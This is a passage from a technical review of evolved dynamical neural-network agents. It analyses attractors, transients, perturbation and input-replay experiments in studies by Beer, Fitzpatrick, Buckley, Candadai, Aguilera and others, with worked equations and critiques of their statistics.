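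Beer's analysis therefore needs steady states to explain which way the network pushes the agent at each position, and transients to explain whether the push lasts long enough to turn it. Their effects could be separated here with the test suggested earlier for Buhrmann and colleagues' agent, which changes the time constants without moving the attractors. If the agent still scanned and chose as before, the lag would matter less than the overshoots suggest.

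### The neurons behind the map

The third level of the analysis explains where the velocity fields come from. Beer computed a separate field for each of interneurons 8, 9, 11 and 12, showing how much that neuron contributes to the settled velocity at each position. For circles, the sum of these four fields closely resembles the field of the whole network. Beer left out the fifth, interneuron 10, because it seemed to play no significant role.

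The sum is only approximate because a motor neuron's output depends on $\sigma$, whose curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1. The neuron's settled state is a weighted sum of the interneurons' outputs. Their contributions to its output add up well in the middle of the curve, but near the ends an extra contribution has little effect.

This part of the analysis uses only steady states, and it explains only the map. Someone who knew all four contributions could predict how the agent would start to move if the object had been in one place for a long time, but to predict the scanning they would also have to include the agent's movement and the object's fall. Zednik calls the result a mechanistic explanation in which the environment is part of the mechanism.

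### Two rays and two neurons

A network of five interconnected neurons is hard to analyze directly, so Fitzpatrick first ran experiments on the agent's behaviour and used the results to narrow down where to look in the network.

To find out which sensors mattered, Fitzpatrick first blinded them one at a time. The results were hard to interpret because a blinded agent may also fail to approach the object or to follow it. Fitzpatrick therefore let one sensor respond as if the object had the opposite shape, while the other six responded to the real one. This changed the sensor's reading only when shape made a difference to it. For objects that started on the agent's right, only the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre proved important for the choice. For objects that started on the left, the important sensors were the mirror-image pair.

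During the sensitive period, a diamond was wide enough to activate both sensors at once for a while. A circle activated one sensor and then, after a gap, the other. When Fitzpatrick artificially varied the length of this gap, the agent's response ranged from full attraction to full repulsion. Replacing the distance readings with a simple on or off signal only made the agent slightly less efficient at catching. The agent was therefore using the timing of the two signals, which depends on its own movement as well as on the object's width.

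Large differences in the network between circle and diamond trials appeared only late. They resulted from the agent being near the object or far from it, so they could not explain how it got there. To find the causes, Fitzpatrick "kicked" each interneuron at different moments, making a small, sudden change to its state. Kicks to three of the five had little effect at any time. Kicks to the other two also mostly had little effect, but during the sensitive period they could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. Which two neurons mattered depended on which side the object came from.

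All five interneurons correlated with the object's width, but the kicks showed, as recordings could not, that only two of them could change the outcome, and only for a short time. Fitzpatrick calls this moment a bifurcation because the agent's possible paths divide there. This is a looser use of the word than usual, and the experiment did not look for any change in the attractors.

Both agents move before they choose, and the choice develops during the movement. Neither researcher needed an internal circle detector to explain the choice. But Beer's agent scans repeatedly, whereas Fitzpatrick's makes one approach and then stays or leaves. Fitzpatrick also did not compute steady-state velocity fields, so the second dissection cannot be used to confirm Beer's account of overshoots and reversals.

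### Whether the network "knows" the difference

Beer wrote that the network alone does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, meaning that the distinction arises over time as network, body and environment interact. The network still responds differently to the two shapes. Beer drew separate velocity fields for them, and details of these fields help to explain why the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds. But the settled velocity also depends on where the object is, so a movement towards the object does not by itself indicate a circle. The agent's final position does distinguish the shapes, and it results from a whole sequence of movements and new inputs.

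Velocity fields that pointed towards the object from every position for circles, and away from it for diamonds, would be evidence against Beer's conclusion, because the network could then choose correctly from a still view, without scanning. An interneuron would also be evidence against the conclusion if it took one value for circles and another for diamonds, wherever the object was, and if an experimenter could reverse the agent's choice by changing that value.

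In *Mind/body problems?*, a commentary on Beer's paper, De Pinedo and Noble agree that the analysis found no circle or diamond detectors. They add that the equations are not enough to make sense of the agent, because someone who had only the equations might never realize that its activity serves to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer's own explanation depends on that description to sort the paths into catches and avoidances.

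Failing to find a detector is informative only if the method could have found one. In *Making Room for Representation*, Bullock (2003) compares a dynamical analysis to a description of colliding atoms, which would not mention representations even if the system were a conventional AI program full of symbols. Bullock therefore wanted a demonstration that dynamical analysis can reveal representations where they exist. One check would be to build an agent with a known shape detector and see whether Beer's three levels of analysis reveal it.

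Bullock also warned that an agent's internal states might correspond to something that matters to its mechanism but that an observer would not think to look for. In Fitzpatrick's agent, for example, an observer might look for neurons that respond to roundness or corners, but a gap between the signals of two sensors controlled the choice. Fitzpatrick still concluded that the agent used no representation in the conventional sense. The relevant neural states mattered only briefly, and different neurons took over when the object came from the other side.

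### How far one agent can take the argument

The network in Beer's agent sorts objects into two classes without an identifiable detector for either. Researchers can explain the model, a system of 16 equations whose parts constantly affect each other, specifically enough to predict what happens when someone alters it.

This dissection does not show that other agents solve the task in the same way. Fitzpatrick evolved one agent in which a neuron was highly active for diamonds and much less active for circles, so in a recording it would look like a shape detector. Fitzpatrick argued that this would not make the neuron a representation unless something else in the agent used it as one. Perturbing that neuron would at least show whether its activity affected the choice. Either way, agents with the same type of network can evolve different internal organization for the same task.

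The task may also be too easy to reveal much about the need for internal states. Mirolli (2012) points out in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* that agents without any can do well at it. Fitzpatrick tried to make it harder by giving circles and diamonds the same width. The best agent from this search approached the object to reach a standard distance from it at a standard time, then drifted closer or further away depending on small differences in its sensor readings. This worked, but not robustly. Fitzpatrick also evolved an agent that caught circles falling straight down and avoided circles that wriggled. It too approached first, then responded to the wriggle once the circle had fallen far enough for the movement to be easy to detect.

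Fitzpatrick's simulations had no noise in the sensors, motors or anything else, which Fitzpatrick considered a cause for concern. During the sensitive period, a small disturbance to one neuron could make the agent catch a diamond it would otherwise have avoided. Noise during that period might do the same, so an agent evolved in a noisy world might need a different strategy.

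## Experiments that separate a network's attractors from its behaviour

Beer's analysis explained how one agent chose between circles and diamonds, but it could not show whether a network with different attractors would have done as well. The search could have produced any network of the given size, and Beer analyzed the one it did produce. To find out whether a behaviour needs certain attractors, an experimenter has to restrict the attractors a network may have and see whether the behaviour still evolves.

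A natural guess is that an agent with two behaviours has two attractors, one for each. Buckley, Fine and colleagues, in *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour* (2008), trace the appeal of this guess to the networks John Hopfield popularised in the 1980s. A Hopfield network is designed to have several resting states. The user supplies an input, waits for the network to settle and treats the resting state it reaches as the recalled item.

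Echo state networks, a later design, gave Buckley and colleagues a reason to doubt the guess. These are large networks with feedback in which the effects of the starting state fade, usually because the network has only one attractor. They still do well at a range of machine-learning tasks, because each input leaves a temporary trace in the network's transients, like ripples from a stone dropped into water. Buckley and colleagues asked whether a network with only one attractor could also control an agent that has to behave differently in different circumstances.

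### A light sensor that changes sides

Their agent is a disc of radius 1 on an endless plane. It has one light sensor and two motors, which steer it by running at different speeds and cannot run backwards. At the start of each trial, a new light appears 10 to 15 units away in a random direction, and the agent has 40 to 60 time units to approach it. Its score depends on how close it is to the light during the last 25 time units.

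Before some trials, the sensor moves from the front of the agent to the back, or from back to front. The agent receives no signal that the sensor has moved. The first trial after a move does not count towards the score, which gives the agent time to adjust.

Moving the sensor is a serious problem because the agent's own body blocks the sensor's view. When the sensor is in front, darkness means that the light is somewhere behind and the agent should turn, but when the sensor is at the back, the same reading means that the light is somewhere ahead and the agent should keep going. The agent therefore needs some way to respond according to where its sensor is.

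The search reached this task in four stages. In stage one, the sensor was always in front. Stage two added sets of trials with the sensor always at the back, and the program reset the network between sets. Stage three moved the sensor once during each set of 12 trials, and stage four moved it three times during each set of 16. The search moved to the next stage once the best agent had scored above 0.8 for 15 generations in a row.

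### Four-neuron networks with one attractor or two

Buckley and colleagues first tried networks without feedback connections. They set every time constant and the simulation's time step to 1, which removes any other memory too. In one step, a neuron's state $y$ becomes

$$y + (-y + \text{input}) = \text{input}$$

so the old state cancels out. None of 70 runs got past stage one. These networks therefore failed before they had to deal with a sensor that moved during a set of trials.

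Buckley and colleagues next did 50 runs with ordinary four-neuron CTRNNs, of which 3 completed the final stage. They started each successful network from 50 random states with no input, let it settle, and found that all three networks had two resting states. They then ran the agents on the task and cut off the light input at various moments. Each network settled to one resting state whenever the sensor was in front and to the other whenever it was at the back.

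In these agents, the attractors match the behaviours exactly. An earlier study of the same task by Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo also found controllers with two attractors. A researcher who analysed only these agents could reasonably have concluded that the task requires two attractors.

To test that conclusion, Buckley and colleagues ran 50 more searches that favoured networks with one attractor. They set all the biases to zero, so that a network with no input can always rest with every neuron at zero. They then accepted only networks that return to this state after a small push. Near the zero state the network is almost linear, and its behaviour depends on a matrix with entries

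$$J_{ii} = \frac{w_{ii} - 1}{\tau_i}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\tau_i} \quad (i \neq j)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight to neuron $i$ from neuron $j$ (the reverse of the order used earlier). Small disturbances die away if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a negative real part. Whenever a mutation broke this condition, the program discarded the result and tried another.

For a single neuron, the condition is that its self-weight is below 1, and such a neuron has only one attractor. A larger network can meet the condition and still have other attractors further away, so the condition makes a single attractor more likely but does not guarantee it.

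Two of these 50 runs succeeded. Each network settled to the same state from every start that Buckley and colleagues tried, both with no input and with constant inputs across the range the agent meets in its lifetime. Fifty random starts would miss a basin that fills 1 per cent of the sampled region about 60 per cent of the time. But these agents' own activity also led back to the one resting state, so a missed basin would not explain how they solved the task.

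The difference between 3 successes and 2 is far too small to show that either kind of network is better. But the two successes are enough to show that two ways of behaving don't require two attractors.

### How input keeps one network in two modes

Buckley and colleagues compared two runs of the same one-attractor agent. Before the second trial, the sensor moved to the back in one run and stayed in front in the other. The second trial began with the light out of the sensor's view in both runs, so the network's activity was identical at first.

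The runs separated when the light came into view. The agent with the unmoved sensor received bursts of light that grew stronger as it approached. The other agent responded in the wrong way, and its input weakened. This unusual input pushed its network's activity into a different region of state space, and by the third trial that agent was approaching the light again with a new pattern of movement.

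A similar disturbance changes the behaviour of the two-attractor agents by moving the network's state across the boundary between two basins. The one-attractor network has only one basin, within which its activity follows one of two roughly repeating patterns. Each pattern leads to light readings that help to keep that pattern going.

A small model makes it easier to see how this is possible. Let us take the network from the earlier worked example, in which $y$ follows its input $x$, and put it in a different world:

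$$T\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + x, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2\tanh(2y)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. As before, every frozen-input portrait of the network has exactly one attractor. If we hold $y$ constant, the world also has only one resting value. But the network and world together have two stable states, one with $x$ and $y$ both close to 2 and one with both close to −2. The coupled system settles into the positive state if both variables start slightly above zero, and into the negative state if both start slightly below.

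If an experimenter now cuts off the network's input, $y$ decays to zero from either state. Buckley and colleagues saw the same thing when they cut off the light. A map of the network's attractors would show no sign of the two lasting states, because they belong to the loop. (The light-seeking agent's modes are repeating patterns and not states of rest, but the same principle applies.)

Buckley and colleagues infer that a one-attractor controller must rely on its environment to maintain at least one of its modes. Slow neurons may also help. Their search drew time constants from between 1 and about 148 time units, and a trial lasted about 50. An unconnected neuron with the largest time constant would keep about 71 per cent of its displacement through a whole trial in the dark. A network with one attractor can therefore hold a memory in a slow transient for a useful length of time.

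Leaving the agent in the dark for 500 time units could separate the two explanations, since the same neuron would by then have only about 3 per cent of its displacement left. An agent that depends on frequent light readings should lose its mode much sooner than one that depends on slow neurons. A two-attractor agent should keep its mode throughout.

### Ten-neuron networks

Buckley and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten neurons. To separate the effects of the two restrictions, they added a third group of networks that had zero biases but did not have to meet the stability condition. Each group had 50 runs. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

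| Type of network | Successful runs | Successes that stayed in one basin during the task | One-basin successes with no other attractor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 14 of 50 (28%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Zero biases only | 22 of 50 (44%) | 12 of 22 (55%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Zero biases and stability condition | 30 of 50 (60%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 24 of 27 (89%) |

By Buckley and colleagues' own figures, exactly half of the solutions in unrestricted networks used a single basin, although they write that the majority did. If we include the networks with zero biases only, the figure is 19 of 36. This is still notable, since nothing in those two searches required the agents to stay in one basin.

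The last column shows another way a count of attractors can mislead. Of the 12 successful zero-bias networks that stayed in one basin, 11 had at least one other attractor that played no part in the task. Each of these 11 agents produced both of its behaviours in one basin, but someone who listed its network's attractors would find two or more and might look for a behaviour to go with each.

Buckley and colleagues suggest that one-basin solutions may become easier to find as networks grow. The evidence is thin, because there were only three unrestricted successes with four neurons. If half of all such solutions used one basin, all three would still use two basins one time in eight.

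Networks with both restrictions succeeded about twice as often as unrestricted ones, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear that the stability condition was responsible. Zero biases alone raised the number of successes from 14 to 22. Adding the stability condition raised it to 30, but chance would produce that further rise more than one time in ten. The searches with the stability condition also started from much smaller weights, between −0.3 and 0.3 instead of −10 and 10. Running the other two groups from equally small weights would show how much the starting weights matter.

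### Tasks that may need several attractors

These experiments do not show that every task can be solved with only one attractor. Buckley and colleagues suggest that some tasks may be "attractor hungry", meaning that an agent could not solve them, or not easily, without multiple attractors. Their example is a task that involves very different timescales. A network with two attractors can keep a piece of information indefinitely by staying in one of them, but a network with one attractor will lose the information unless suitable input arrives from the environment in time.

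In the small model, $y$ falls from 2 to about 0.013 after five time constants without that input. Its sign still indicates which state the system was in, and without noise the loop would return to that state when the input resumed. Random disturbances larger than 0.013 might flip the sign and send the loop to the other state instead.

A task likely to need separate attractors would therefore combine a long delay, some noise and surroundings that give no clue to what happened before. The light-seeking task has no such delay, since a new light appears every 40 to 60 time units and the agent can test its response again. Some other evolved agents keep memories in separate attractors, so the one-attractor solution does not apply to all agents with memory.

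Buckley and colleagues modelled their term on "state hungry", which describes tasks that are hard to solve without some internal memory. They hesitate to claim that any task strictly requires it, because an agent may be able to use its surroundings instead.

### Memory in the agent's position

Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, studied agents with reactive controllers, which have no internal memory, so the motor command at any moment depends only on what the sensors register at that moment. The agents were given two tasks that seem to require memory: turning towards objects by sight when the sensory input was sometimes inverted, and telling objects apart. They performed in ways that an observer would normally explain by internal states.

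Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo explained this performance by the controller's immediate responses together with the agent's recent history of interaction with its environment. That history can affect a memoryless controller because the agent's position depends on everything it has done. If the controller sets the velocity as a function $f$ of the sensor reading $s$, the position after time $t$ is

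$$x(t) = x(0) + \int_0^t f(s(u))\,du$$

The integral adds up every command so far. Two agents with the same controller but different experiences will usually be in different places, where their sensors give different readings.

An agent sits halfway between two equally bright lamps, and its controller moves it towards whichever side looks brighter. A brief flash on the left moves it slightly to the left. When the flash ends, the left lamp is nearer and looks brighter, so the agent continues to the left. The controller stored nothing, and the only trace of the flash was the agent's position, but an observer who saw the flash and then the long journey might think the agent remembered the flash.

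These results are compatible with the 70 failures of Buckley and colleagues' memoryless networks because the tasks differ in how much the environment can store. The lamps stay where they are, so a small displacement continues to affect what the agent sees. In the light-seeking task, each trial places a new light at a random distance and direction on an otherwise empty plane. The agent's position relative to the new light gives no information about where its sensor is, so information from earlier trials is lost unless the network has kept some trace of it.

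The agent's movements could still build up useful information within a single trial. But a memoryless controller always gives the same command in the dark, so the agent drives along a fixed curve or a straight line until light reaches the sensor. The best path is a turn when the sensor is in front and nearly a straight line when it is at the back. A compromise might work in principle. Buckley and colleagues conclude only that the task is difficult, or perhaps impossible, for a reactive controller.

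That caution is appropriate because the search often failed even for networks that could do the task. Only 5 of the 100 four-neuron runs with feedback succeeded. If memoryless networks had the same chance of success as the two in 50 with a single attractor, 70 failures in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time. The conflict between the two responses to darkness is a better reason to expect memoryless networks to fail than the number of runs.

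An agent can also store information both inside and outside its network. *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* describes robots that choose which way to turn at T-junctions based on stimuli they met earlier. Some of them keep this information partly in internal states and partly by offloading it to something outside the controller, such as their own position. The combination may work better than either method alone. The effect of the internal states also depends on how the robot generally reacts to its surroundings. It is therefore risky to conclude that internal memory alone produces the behaviour just because the network has some, or that the network has no memory just because the robot offloads successfully.

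### One network with two tasks

Candadai and Izquierdo's evolved agent, described earlier, does two different jobs, whereas the light-seeking agent does one job in two ways. It catches circles while avoiding lines, and it balances a pole. The pole stands on the agent's centre, and the agent has to move beneath it to keep it upright. The agent senses the pole through the same seven rays it uses for falling objects, and cannot detect the pole when it is between rays. The agent fails if the pole falls past the outermost rays or if the agent moves more than 45 units from where it started.

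Candadai and Izquierdo first checked that the two tasks are different. Agents evolved only to balance the pole did no better than random agents on the task with circles and lines, and agents evolved only for that task were only slightly better than random at balancing. Candadai and Izquierdo then evolved agents for both tasks, multiplying the two scores so that an agent could not make up for failure at one task by excelling at the other.

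The smallest network that could do either task alone had two interneurons, and a network of that size could also do both. The best agent scored 95.8 per cent on the task with circles and lines and 95.4 per cent on pole-balancing. It evolved for 500 generations on pole-balancing alone, then for 1,500 on both tasks. Its network used the same weights for both tasks.

Candadai and Izquierdo drew frozen-input portraits for positions that the agent meets while catching circles, avoiding lines and balancing the pole. Every portrait had just one resting state, so counting attractors does not distinguish the three behaviours. Mapping the locations of the resting states does show some differences, because each behaviour had some locations of its own, although others occurred in more than one behaviour.

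They also found the stretch mentioned earlier, in which the interneurons and motor neurons behaved almost identically during circle-catching and pole-balancing. They conclude that only a study of the whole system of brain, body and environment could explain how the same neural activity produced different behaviours.

However, the activity was indistinguishable only from the interneurons onward. Each ray has its own sensory neuron, which is also part of the network. While the activity matched, the agent kept the circle on ray 1, at the edge of its view, but kept the pole around ray 3, from where it swung across rays 4, 5 and 6. A recording that includes the sensory neurons therefore distinguishes the two behaviours immediately.

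The equations show how the difference disappears at that point. Interneuron $i$ receives a single sum of the seven sensory outputs $o_k$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{7} w_{ki}\,o_k$$

With two interneurons, there are only two such sums. They cannot determine seven separate numbers, so many different sensor patterns affect the rest of the network in exactly the same way. If two patterns keep giving the same sums for a while, and the interneurons start in the same state, the interneurons must behave identically over that time. Surprisingly, the agent's own movements produced matching sums in two such different tasks.

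The outputs of the motor neurons, which set the agent's acceleration, also matched, so the agent sped up and slowed down in the same way in both tasks. The behaviours differed in their effects, since the movements followed a falling circle in one task and kept a pole upright in the other. Whether the agent was doing one thing or two during that stretch depends on whether we describe its movements or their effects.

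Candadai and Izquierdo explain the match by a shared skill, keeping an object lined up with a ray. The pole is thin enough to touch only one ray at a time, so the agent can balance it near the middle. A circle in the middle would touch several rays, so the agent keeps it at the edge. The agent gets the circle and the pole into these positions by moving differently before the shared stretch. To explain why the object is on one ray and not another, a researcher has to trace those earlier movements through the loop of network, body and environment. That part of their conclusion still holds, even though a complete recording of the network is enough to identify the task under way.

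The evidence about transients is weaker. Candadai and Izquierdo argue that the input might change before the network settles, which would keep it away from its attractors. But their search allowed time constants only between 1 and 2, and the objects fell at 0.3 units per second, taking more than three seconds to fall one unit. The fall alone gives the network plenty of time to settle. However, input can change much faster when the agent's movement makes an object cross the edge of a ray, and feedback can make a network settle more slowly than its time constants alone would. Measuring the distance between the network's state and its current resting state at each moment would show how much these effects keep it from settling.

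### The same network in different bodies

Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, evolved one circuit for both walking and chemotaxis. According to Candadai and Izquierdo, the network performed each behaviour in a different body, with no change to its parameters. Someone who knew only the weights could not tell which behaviour the agent would produce.

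In *Environmental Feedback Drives Multiple Behaviors from the Same Neural Circuit* (2013), Williams and Beer used a different motor system for each task, so the network's actions produced different feedback, which drove it into different patterns of activity. In *The Evolution and Analysis of Action Switching in Embodied Agents* (2014), Agmon and Beer kept the motor system the same but gave their agent separate sensors for different stimuli. The agent switched between the actions associated with those stimuli.

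Some of these designs support the loop claim better than others. In Agmon and Beer's design, each stimulus has its own sensor, so the active sensor may be enough to determine the action even if the agent's movements have no effect on its input. The design alone does not show that the loop is responsible for the switch. In Williams and Beer's model, only the motor system differs, so the difference can affect the network only through the consequences of the network's own outputs. Candadai and Izquierdo's agent has the same sensors and motors in both tasks, but the pole and the falling objects produce different patterns of input.

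### How common such agents are

Buckley and colleagues came closer than Candadai and Izquierdo to measuring how common one-basin solutions are, because they classified all 66 successful ten-neuron networks and not only the best one. But their figures come from one task and one search method. When they restricted the networks' biases and stability, the share of successful networks that stayed in one basin rose from 50 to 90 per cent. A different task, a noisier world or a longer delay between lights could also change that share.

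We cannot determine from the number of attractors whether an agent has to produce its own input. The one-attractor agent stayed in the right mode while its movements shaped the light it received, but a recording of the same light readings might have had the same effect.

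## Experiments that cut the loop and replay recorded input

An agent in a closed loop helps cause the input it receives. To separate receiving input from causing it, researchers record the input from a closed-loop run and replay it to a network that can no longer affect it. In the full design, they run the same controller in three conditions: acting in its world as usual, receiving no input, and receiving replayed input while its motor commands have no effect.

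In *Shrunken Social Brains*, evolved agents with two neurons interacted with a partner, while agents with three neurons ran alone with their input set to zero. The activity of the smaller networks was more complex, in that it took more dimensions to reconstruct. Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, ask whether a partner is merely a source of complex input. Without a replay, the comparison cannot answer this, because the agents that ran alone had neither a partner nor input. A replay keeps the input and removes only the network's influence over it.

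### What a replay can show

As noted earlier, a network's full equation determines its response to any sequence of inputs from a given starting state. Where the input comes from makes no difference. A replayed network with the same weights and starting state, and no noise, must therefore repeat the original run exactly. If a replay turns out differently, then the starting state, the noise or the weights must have differed. (In a network that learns, the connection strengths change over time, so they are part of the state and have to match too.)

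For the one-attractor agent that sought lights, replaying a recording of its light readings would therefore have kept its network in the same mode, provided that the network started in the same state.

A replay can still be informative when something differs from the original run, because it shows how that difference develops. In the closed loop, a disturbed network moves the agent differently and so changes its next input, whereas a replay supplies the recorded input regardless of what the network does.

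The small model from the discussion of that agent, with network time constant $T$ and stable states near 2 and −2, illustrates this. Suppose we record $x$ in the positive state and replay it. If the network starts at $y = 2$, nothing changes. If it starts at $y = -2$, then

$$y(t) = 2 - 4e^{-t/T}$$

and it reaches 1.97 after five time constants. In the closed loop, with $x$ also at −2, it would have stayed at −2. The replay therefore agrees or disagrees with the closed loop depending on where the network starts, although the two stable states depend on the loop in either case.

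### A gradient climber with one neural variable

Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, compared all three conditions in a simulated robot that climbs a gradient, such as the light around a lamp. They did not evolve this agent but set its parameters by trial and error. Its controller is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz (HKB) equation, which its inventors devised in 1985 to describe how people coordinate rhythmic movements of both hands. The equation treats the "brain" as two coupled oscillators and follows only the difference $\varphi$ between their phases:

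$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \Delta\omega + s\frac{d\eta}{dt} - a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

Here $\Delta\omega$ is the difference between the oscillators' natural frequencies, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of their coupling. The agent senses only changes in the stimulus $\eta$, multiplied by the sensor gain $s$. The speeds of its two motors are proportional to $\cos\varphi$ and $\cos(\varphi + c)$. Aguilera and colleagues used $\Delta\omega = 1$, $a = 5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 5$, and varied $s$ from 0 to 15.

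At gains up to about 2.4, the agent kept turning in a corkscrew path. At 2.5 it took its most direct route to the peak, and from 2.6 upwards it spiralled in slowly. The attractor of the whole system is a circular path around the peak. The stimulus does not change along that path, so the input is zero and $\varphi$ rests at 0.11, the same value as in the isolated equation. The loop therefore affects the transients, as the agent approaches the circle.

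We can calculate that effect by adding the equations for the agent's distance and direction from the peak. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ for small disturbances to the circular path satisfy

$$(\lambda + 8.87)(\lambda^2 + 0.37) + 1.92\,s\,\lambda = 0$$

At $s = 0$ the two brackets separate. The left one gives −8.87, the eigenvalue of the isolated network, and the right one describes a blind agent driving around a fixed circle. Any positive gain mixes the two. At $s = 2.5$ the eigenvalues are −8.30 and −0.29 ± 0.56i, so part of a disturbance oscillates and fades about 30 times more slowly than it would in the isolated network. Aguilera and colleagues found that these oscillations disappeared at a gain of about 5.1 and that faster ones appeared at about 10.4. The corkscrew movement ended at a gain near 2.4, together with an abrupt change around the system's unstable resting point.

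None of these changes can appear in the network without input, because its equation no longer contains $s$. This is good evidence for the loop claim, though Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that a system of one variable is hard to compare with a system of three.

For the replay, they gave a second copy of the network the input that the first one produced. Near the attractor, the state $\varphi^*$ of this copy is

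$$\varphi^*(t) = \varphi(t) + [\varphi^*(0) - \varphi(0)]\,e^{-8.87t}$$

The two differ only in how they started, and a starting difference of 0.1 falls to about 0.00001 within a second.

Aguilera and colleagues then added separate random noise to each network. The difference between the two noise signals had a variance of 0.0002, and the difference between the networks' states had a variance of 0.00123, about six times as much. They concluded that a replayed network fluctuates more than one in a closed loop. But any two copies with separate noise will drift apart to some extent, even if both receive the same recording, so the variance of the difference does not show which network fluctuates more. Determining that would require comparing the variance of $\varphi^*$ with that of $\varphi$.

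In a last test, they plotted how fast the phase difference changed at each of its values, which they called the dynamic signature of gradient climbing. The replayed network's plot was a blurred copy of the isolated equation's curve, but the closed loop's plot had a different shape. To sample many situations, they reset the agent to random values every 20 milliseconds. They list $\varphi$, $\eta$ and the agent's direction as reset, but not $\varphi^*$. If $\varphi^*$ was not reset, the replayed network would have started each interval in a different state from the original. Near the attractor, such a difference shrinks by only about 16 per cent in 20 milliseconds, so the replayed network would have kept receiving input that another state had produced.

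If $\varphi^*$ had started each interval equal to $\varphi$, the two plots would have been identical. The signatures show that the closed loop ties the input to the network's present state, but they are not evidence that a network in a given state responds differently to input it did not cause.

### Three oscillators and two lights

The HKB network's starting state soon stops affecting its activity, so a replay reveals little. In *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016) repeated the comparison with an evolved agent that has a much longer memory. Its controller consists of three oscillators, each connected to the other two. One receives signals from sensors for light A, another from sensors for light B, and the third drives the motors. When an oscillator's phase relative to the others strays too far from its preferred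 value, its incoming connections change in strength.

The search ran for 500 generations with a population of 20. It rewarded agents for approaching a steady light, sometimes with a blinking light of the other type nearby as a distraction. Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran then tested the best agent with one steady light of each type, equally bright, and replaced the pair every 1,250 time steps. The agent chose the same type of light for several trials in a row before switching its preference.

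They reduced the activity at each moment to ten yes-or-no values. Three record whether each oscillator is ahead of the average phase, six record whether each connection is stronger than average, and one records which light the agent reaches in that trial. They called a combination of values metastable if it occurred more often than every combination that differs from it in one value. The idea is that the system tends to stay near such a state for a while before moving on. The table gives the average number of metastable states in 100 samples.

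| Values included | Closed loop | Replayed input |
|---|---|---|
| Phases and connections | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Phases, connections and light reached | 17.2 | 13.1 |

The closed loop had about four more metastable states than the replay when the description included the light, and two more when it did not. Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran infer that some of these states belong to the whole system of brain, body and environment. But including the light also added two states in the replay, so some states that appear only when the light is included don't depend on a working loop. Their definition of a metastable state also uses how often the state occurs, not how long it lasts each time.

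They then measured mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the closed loop, the pattern of strong and weak connections gradually accumulated information about which light the agent would reach at the end of six trials, but in the replay it accumulated none. They also measured transfer entropy, or how much the past of one quantity improves predictions of another beyond what the other's own past provides. The replay reduced transfer entropy from the connections to the agent's choice of light.

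Part of this follows from the design. If the choice in the replay is the one the recorded agent made, as the description implies, the replayed network's connections could not have influenced it. The loss of information from the connections is more interesting, because the same input would have produced the same connections if the network had started in the same state. Runs in both conditions began from random initial states, and the model as described adds no noise to the oscillators, so the difference must come from different starting phases or connection strengths.

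The results suggest that the recorded input did not bring a network with different connections into line with the original, whereas it did so within a second for the HKB network. In the closed loop, an agent with different connections makes different choices, and those choices shape the input that then alters its connections. The recorded input had developed alongside another agent's connections, so it did not reinforce the connections of the network receiving it.

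A better-controlled version would start the replayed network with the recorded agent's phases and connection strengths. All 17 states should reappear. The experimenter could then change one connection slightly, both in the replay and in the closed loop, and measure how long the effect lasts in each.

### Live partners and recorded ones

Murray and Trevarthen used a similar design with infants in a 1985 experiment. Two-month-olds interacted with their mothers over a live video link. When the infants instead saw a recording of their mother from earlier in the session, they became distressed or withdrew. One explanation is that infants can innately detect whether someone is responding to them.

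*Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction* (Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka, 2007) describes an experiment with adults by Auvray, Lenay and Stewart. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along the same one-dimensional track and felt a touch on a finger when it crossed the other person, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copied the other person's movements at a distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person, and about 70 per cent of their clicks were correct.

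A touch from the other person's shadow was as likely to prompt a click as a touch from the person. People clicked correctly more often because they met each other more often than they met the shadows. When someone explored a shadow, its owner felt nothing and moved on, taking the shadow along. When two people met, both felt the touch and turned back.

Di Paolo and colleagues evolved pairs of agents to test whether an agent could distinguish a live partner from a recording. One agent scored by crossing its live partner often and a recording of that partner rarely. It evolved to do both, and it behaved differently with the live partner and the recording even when it started in the same position and neural state. The remaining difference was noise in its sensors. A live partner followed the agent's small deviations and brought it back, so the pair tolerated the noise. The recording could not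 follow, so the deviations grew until the agent left.

Di Paolo and colleagues replayed the partner's movements, whereas Aguilera and colleagues replayed the agent's sensor readings. With the partner's movements replayed, the agent could still change its own input by moving, so the replay cut only the part of the loop that runs through the partner.

Selection had rewarded these agents for avoiding recordings, so Froese and Di Paolo removed that reward in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction* (2008). Their two agents were identical, each with three neurons and a single sensor that was on when the agents overlapped. The agents had to find each other and travel together in one direction. Their score was the distance from the start to the point where they last crossed, divided by ten. At each time step, the sensor had a 5 per cent chance of giving the wrong reading, and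 the motors were also noisy.

In 150 live trials, the mean score was 268. Froese and Di Paolo then recorded the partner's movements from the best trial, which had scored 321, and replayed them in 150 new trials. The agent started with the same position and neural activity as in the best trial, and only its own noise differed, but its mean score fell to 19. If they had also replayed the noise from the best trial, the agent would have scored 321 again.

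The result is therefore about stability, and a small model shows how it can arise. Let $g$ be the error in the spacing between two agents. Suppose that the error grows by itself at a rate of 1.5 and that each agent's response reduces it at a rate of 1. Then

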